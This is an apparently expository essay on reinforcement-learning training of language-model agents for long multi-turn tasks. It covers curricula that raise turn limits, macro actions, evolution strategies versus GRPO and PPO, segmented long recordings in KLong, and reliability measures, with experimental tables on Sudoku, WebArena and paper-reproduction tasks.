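A good memory is of little use at turn 200 if the policy hasn't learned what to do there. One remedy is to train on long episodes. This can work well for imitation, as it did in the table workflows of Nie and colleagues, where the training data contained the right action for every turn. In reinforcement learning, however, an agent has to reach a success by itself before it can learn from it, and long episodes make this much harder.

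Researchers have mainly responded either by starting with short episodes and lengthening them as the agent improves, or by redesigning the task to take fewer turns.

### Why long episodes are hard to learn from

GRPO learns only from groups of attempts that include both successes and failures. The table shows how often a group of eight attempts contains both outcomes, assuming the agent is equally accurate on every turn and never corrects a mistake.

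| Required turns | Success at 90% accuracy per turn | Groups with both outcomes | Success at 99% accuracy per turn | Groups with both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 98% | 95% | 33% |
| 15 | 21% | 84% | 86% | 70% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 4% | 61% | 98% |
| 256 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 7.6% | 47% |

The basic argument for lengthening episodes during training is that longer tasks become more useful as an agent becomes more accurate. An agent with 90% accuracy learns from nearly every group of 5-turn tasks but from only one group in 25 when the tasks take 50 turns. For an agent with 99% accuracy, 5-turn tasks are usually too easy to learn from, and 50-turn tasks are much more useful.

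*h1* (2025) proves a related result for a simplified model of multi-step reasoning. Training directly at the full length requires a batch size that grows exponentially with that length, because so few attempts earn a reward. Starting with short problems and gradually lengthening them requires exponentially fewer samples. The proof assumes that training on earlier steps can't improve the skill specific to a later one. That assumption implies that every length has to appear in training, which is disputed for agents.

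Long episodes also make it harder to tell which actions deserve credit. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ESOpt*, describe the problem using the basic policy-gradient update for an episode of $H$ turns,

$$\hat g = (R-b)\,(g_1 + g_2 + \cdots + g_H),$$

where $R$ is the final reward, $b$ a baseline such as the group's average, and $g_t$ the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make the action at turn $t$ more likely. Each turn adds a term, and the same reward multiplies all of them. If no single action has much influence on the reward and the terms are roughly uncorrelated, the variance of the update grows in proportion to $H$. An equally precise update would then take about 16 times as many attempts at 256 turns as at 16, even if successes were just as common.

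Training on longer tasks also takes more computing time. In one of Zheng and colleagues' experiments, GRPO training took 5.4 hours on four H100 processors when the tasks required 5 turns, and 19.0 hours when they required 15.

### The same puzzle at three lengths

That experiment used Sudoku puzzles with 5, 10 or 15 empty cells. A valid action fills at most one cell, so a puzzle takes at least as many turns as it has empty cells. The agent gets a reward only for completing the puzzle. Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B separately at each length with several methods, and tested each trained model at the length it was trained on.

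| Training | 5 turns | 10 turns | 15 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 31.3% | 10.4% |
| PPO | 90.6% | 56.3% | 0.0% |
| GRPO, better of two runs | 85.4% | 67.7% | 40.6% |
| Evolution strategies | 89.6% | 62.5% | 53.1% |

PPO, which trains a second model (the critic) to estimate how well an episode is going, did best on the shortest puzzles. On the longest puzzles, the agent performed worse after PPO training than before it. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the critic having too few rewards to learn from, which made its estimates for individual turns useless.

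Evolution strategies, the method that Zheng and colleagues favour, avoids judging individual turns. The software makes small random changes to all the model's parameters, runs each altered model through a whole episode, and moves the parameters towards the changes that earned high rewards:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat R_i\,\epsilon_i.$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of parameters, $\epsilon_i$ the $i$-th random change, $\hat R_i$ its reward relative to the others, $G$ the number of altered models and $\alpha$ the step size. Each episode tests one random change, however many turns the episode takes, so the update has no sum over turns.

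The method's 12.5-point lead over GRPO at 15 turns is suggestive but small, amounting to four puzzles in a test set of 32. The other GRPO run, which sampled actions differently during training, scored only 30.2% at that length. Evolution strategies also need many altered models. In a simpler version of the method, cutting $G$ from 16 to 8 reduced final success on 15-turn puzzles from 22.9% to 3.0%.

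The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of length either, because puzzles with more empty cells have fewer clues. The untrained model solved 63.5% of 5-turn puzzles and 10.4% of 15-turn ones. If its error rate per turn had been the same at both lengths, it would have solved about 26% of the 15-turn puzzles, so the individual decisions were probably harder in the longer puzzles.

### Fewer turns for the same task

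In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of task length by building tasks with identical decision rules that differed only in how many actions they required. They found that increasing the length alone made reinforcement learning severely unstable. The tasks included Sudoku, web navigation and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles out of the way to free a car. The main model was Qwen3-1.7B, according to labindex's *horizon length*, a short note on the paper.

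Kim and colleagues restored stability by reducing the number of decisions. One way is to use macro actions, which combine several steps in a single turn, such as filling three Sudoku cells at once. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that letting the model choose how many steps to combine worked better than a fixed number. Another way is to divide the task into subgoals that software can check, such as completing one 3-by-3 box. The agent gets a reward for each box, so a mistake in the last box no longer counts against the correct work in the first.

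Combining steps into macro actions makes success more likely if some errors, such as a malformed command or a misread board, occur once per turn instead of once per cell. With a 2% chance of such an error per turn, an agent avoids them all 40% of the time over 45 turns and 74% of the time over 15. Having fewer turns also makes credit assignment easier. But combining steps doesn't reduce errors that occur once per cell. If an agent fills each cell correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others, it fills 45 cells correctly with probability $p^{45}$, whether it takes 45 turns or 15.

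The drawback is that the agent commits to later steps before seeing the result of the first. This matters little in Sudoku, because the whole puzzle is visible from the start. But a coding agent that commits to ten edits before running a test may build nine of them on a mistake in the first.

Kim and colleagues also found that models trained with fewer decisions per task did better on versions of the task longer than those they had trained on. They call this horizon generalization, a term Myers and Ji had used earlier for goal-reaching policies. According to WisPaper, a model trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could still solve puzzles with 45.

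WisPaper attributes this to higher accuracy per step. For instance, raising per-cell accuracy from 97% to 99.5% would increase the success rate on 45 cells from 25% to 80%. Stable training on short puzzles could therefore improve long runs more than unstable training on long puzzles.

This seems to conflict with Nie and colleagues' result, in which an agent that solved every 4-action task solved none that took 16 actions. The difference may come from the structure of the tasks. A Sudoku puzzle that starts with 45 empty cells has 30 left after 15 correct moves, which is within the training range, so only the opening is unfamiliar. In the table workflows, each action adds a table, so the agent moves further from the states it was trained on.

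Sudoku is thus a favourable case for horizon generalization, and an increase from 30 cells to 45 is small compared with one from 16 turns to 256. WisPaper reports that even within Sudoku, the models struggled with puzzles that required a solving technique they had not been trained on.

### Raising the turn limit in stages

Many tasks have no convenient macro actions. For example, an agent on an unfamiliar website has to look at each page before choosing where to click. To study how the turn limit in training affects such agents, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, trained Gemma 3 12B on WebArena's simulated websites with limits of 5, 10 or 20 turns, then tested it with a limit of 30. They trained the model to imitate only successful episodes.

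The agent trained with a limit of 5 steps learned quickly, then got worse as training continued. In tests it often stopped too early, although it had many more steps available. Most of the tasks take about six steps, so a limit of 5 excludes many successful episodes and leaves little data to learn from.

The agent with a limit of 20 learned much more slowly. Its successful episodes contained a lot of wandering, such as clicking random links and going back, and it initially learned to repeat those actions as though they had caused the success. It recovered after several rounds of training. The longer limit eventually helped on a site for managing online content, where tasks require exploration, but made little difference on a simpler discussion forum.

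Prompting alone can reduce early stopping somewhat. When the untrained agent declared a task finished, Shen and colleagues told it to pause and reconsider. It changed its action about a quarter of the time, and success rose from about 23% to at least 28%, a gain of about three tasks on a test of 62. Repeatedly asking the agent to reconsider could also make it replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

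Shen and colleagues then raised the training limit in stages. With $h_i$ for the limit in round $i$ of training, they compared two schedules:

$$h_i = \min(10+i,\;30) \qquad\text{and}\qquad h_i = \min(10\,i,\;30).$$

The faster schedule, which multiplies the step limit, reached 30 steps in the third round, and its agent scored 32.25% after ten rounds. The slower schedule, which adds to the limit, had reached only 20 steps after ten rounds, and its agent scored 29.5%. The comparison therefore reflects both how long the episodes became and how gradually they grew.

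Larger experiments used the faster schedule and thousands of generated training tasks. The table shows success on the full WebArena and on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on real websites.

| Training limit | WebVoyager, 427 tasks | WebArena, 812 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Fixed at 10 | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Fixed at 30 | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Raised from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

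On WebVoyager, training with a fixed limit of 30 steps gave worse results than no training. The agent explored aimlessly and took more and more steps. When the limit rose during training, episodes first became shorter, then grew longer once the limit reached its maximum.

In one task, the agent had to find an apple pie recipe with at least four stars and 50 reviews. Early in training, it kept retrying the first recipe it found. After the limit rose, it learned to return to the list and try others. But it also began going back to the search engine whenever something failed. On Amazon and GitHub, where a site's own menus and filters often work better, it did worse than the agent with a fixed limit of 10 (48.3% against 74.1% on Amazon, and 45.2% against 70.9% on GitHub).

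In *AgentGym-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with search agents. Early in training, a limit of 10 turns gave higher rewards than a limit of 5, but performance then collapsed. Training with the 5-turn limit was stable, but performance levelled off. Raising the limit in stages avoided the collapse and reached the highest reward.

The improvements in final scores were smaller. For a 7-billion-parameter model, staged limits raised success from 34.0% to 38.3% on search questions, from 89% to 91% in a crafting game and from 92.2% to 96.7% in a grid world. On WebArena, the paper's table shows an increase from 22% to 26%, which is probably a difference of two tasks out of 50. The paper's text lists the starting figure as 16% instead. The collapse at a fixed limit is stronger evidence for staged training than these differences are.

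No single turn limit is safe for every agent. A ten-turn limit led to collapse in Xi and colleagues' search experiment but was a good starting point for Shen and colleagues' web agents. In the budget comparison described earlier, training search agents with 32 turns instead of 4 mostly lowered their accuracy.

### Using successful runs to set the limit

A schedule fixed in advance keeps raising the limit whether or not the agent benefits. *Elastic Horizon* adjusts it according to how many turns the agent's successful episodes take. After each round of training, the software finds the length $\hat B$ that 90% of recent successes stay within, adds some room for exploration $\Delta$, and moves the limit $K$ part of the way there:

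$$K_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)K + \alpha(\hat B + \Delta).$$

Suppose the limit is 30 turns, 90% of successes take at most 18 turns, $\Delta$ is 5 and $\alpha$ is 0.2. The target is 18 + 5 = 23 turns, and the limit moves 20% of the way there, from 30 to 28.6. If the agent later succeeds on longer tasks, the limit rises again.

The method responds to the plateau on AppWorld mentioned earlier, which also appeared on BFCL, a test of tool use. The limit at which success levelled off depended on the task. The controller brought the limit into the plateau range whether it started at 10 or 50. The paper reports that the method achieved the best success rates with both the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, and used up to 25% fewer tokens per training step on AppWorld.

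A plateau shows how many turns the agent can currently use, which may be far fewer than the task requires. The controller relies only on successes, and a run can't succeed if it needs more turns than the current limit allows. Suppose half the tasks take 10 turns, the other half take 60, and the agent can solve only the short ones. The limit will settle slightly above 10, and the agent will never get the chance to complete a long task. The method therefore works best when tasks come in a range of lengths, so that each success brings slightly longer tasks within reach.

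### Training on tasks that take hours

The web and search agents were trained on runs of at most about 30 turns. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter model for far longer runs. The model's main task was to read a machine-learning paper and reproduce its experiments in code. A full attempt can take more than 12 hours, so ordinary reinforcement learning on complete attempts is impractical.

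The researchers first collected thousands of recordings from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, many of them far too long for the model's context window. They cut each recording into overlapping pieces and put the task and the part where the agent reads the paper at the start of every piece. If $p$ is this opening, a piece beginning at turn $t$ is

$$[\,p,\;s_t,a_t,\;s_{t+1},a_{t+1},\ldots,\;s_{t+L-1},a_{t+L-1}\,],$$

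where $s$ stands for what the agent observed, $a$ for its action and $L$ for the number of turns in the piece. Every piece fits in the window, and together they cover the recording from beginning to end. The model learns what to do late in a project without having to read everything that came before.

Reinforcement learning followed in three stages, with time limits of two, four and six hours. The software stopped each attempt at the limit, and another model scored the unfinished code against a detailed list of criteria. This partial credit was essential because nearly every attempt that ran out of time would have scored zero if the reward had been 1 for a complete reproduction and 0 otherwise.

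| Training | Average score on 20 papers |
|---|---|
| General fine-tuning | 38.6 |
| Adding the divided recordings | 55.9 |
| Adding reinforcement learning, up to 2 hours | 57.3 |
| Up to 4 hours | 58.7 |
| Up to 6 hours | 62.6 |

Training on the recordings lengthened the average run from 115 to 733 turns and from 1.5 to 8.9 hours. This is good evidence that an agent can learn to keep working usefully for hundreds of turns, but weaker evidence that the length of the recordings was responsible, because they also taught the model how to reproduce papers, which the general fine-tuning had not covered. A comparison with a model trained on the same recordings cut off after 100 turns would have separated the two effects. Early in a run, the agent software also blocked the command for ending the task, so some of the persistence didn't come from training.

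The reinforcement learning results have a similar weakness. The model with the six-hour limit had already gone through all the earlier stages, so it had more training as well as longer episodes. A higher time limit may also not add many turns, because the agent acts most often at the start and later spends much of its time waiting for experiments.

The gains from reinforcement learning carried over only slightly to other work. The model solved 314 of 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified, up from 304, and 8 of 48 hard command-line tasks, up from 7. It also solved 23 of 300 security tasks, up from 15.

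### Reliability and new abilities

A higher success rate after training can mean that the agent solves tasks that used to be beyond it, or that it solves more consistently what it could already do. Pass@(K,T), the measure from *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, helps to distinguish them. If $s_x(T)$ is the chance that one attempt at task $x$ succeeds within $T$ turns, then

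$$\text{Pass@}(K,T) = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\,1-(1-s_x(T))^K\,\bigr]$$

is the average chance that at least one of $K$ attempts does.

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each task on any attempt. It scores 50% with one attempt per task and 94% with four. After training, it always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest, so it scores 60% with one attempt or four. Training has made it more reliable but reduced the range of tasks it can solve.

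A milder version of this appears in Zheng and colleagues' results on tool use, where agents had up to 50 turns to solve maths problems with Python or answer questions about scanned documents.

| Training | Maths, 1 attempt | Maths, 4 attempts | AIME 2026, 1 attempt | AIME 2026, 4 attempts | Documents, 1 attempt | Documents, 4 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0% | 86.0% | 55.8% | 86.7% | 40.3% | 53.0% |
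| GRPO | 68.8% | 83.0% | 58.3% | 76.7% | 48.0% | 56.0% |
| Evolution strategies | 76.8% | 86.0% | 70.8% | 96.7% | 52.5% | 61.0% |

On both sets of maths problems, GRPO raised success with one attempt and lowered it with four, which suggests that most of the gain came from carrying out familiar solutions more reliably. The declines were three problems in each set, so they could be due to chance. On the document questions, GRPO raised success with both one and four attempts. Greater reliability is useful in a long run even without new solutions, because small error rates compound.

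The turn budget $T$ matters because better execution can take longer. Suppose training teaches an agent to test its work and fix errors, which raises its success rate from 50% to 80% but lengthens a typical run from 6 turns to 12. The trained agent is clearly better with a budget of 16 turns, but with a budget of 8 it runs out of turns on most tasks and scores below the untrained one. Search-R1 lost half its accuracy in this way when it was trained with a budget of 32 turns and tested with only 4.

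### When length has to be trained

Kim and colleagues' results support redesigning a task when the extra turns are mechanical. If an agent has to rename a variable in fifty files, giving it a command that renames the variable in all of them is better than training it to make fifty edits. Redesign also takes less compute, because it shortens both training and every later run. But someone has to know in advance which steps belong together, and subgoals need a reliable check. Software can check whether a Sudoku box is filled in correctly, but it usually can't check whether a research agent has finished a third of its investigation.

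Agents are more likely to need training on longer episodes when each action depends on the result of the last, or when late states look unlike early ones. But length wasn't the only cause of even the sharp failure in the table workflows, since the compact view largely fixed it without further training.

Training on longer recordings may also encourage the unwanted persistence described earlier. In Dang and colleagues' experiments, agents trained on recordings of up to 8,000 tokens finished 89% of their successful runs within 20 turns, compared with 81% for agents trained on recordings of up to 16,000 tokens.

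The divided recordings in *KLong* suggest a compromise, because a short training example can come from late in a task. An agent that has to act well at turn 200 needs practice with the situations that arise there, but it may not need to play through the first 199 turns every time. Reinforcement learning could similarly start short episodes from saved states late in a task. The agent would learn from late states but still get frequent rewards, and it would be easier to tell which actions led to them, as in a short task. It would still need some complete episodes, because saved states from good runs don't contain the mistakes the agent would have made on the way.
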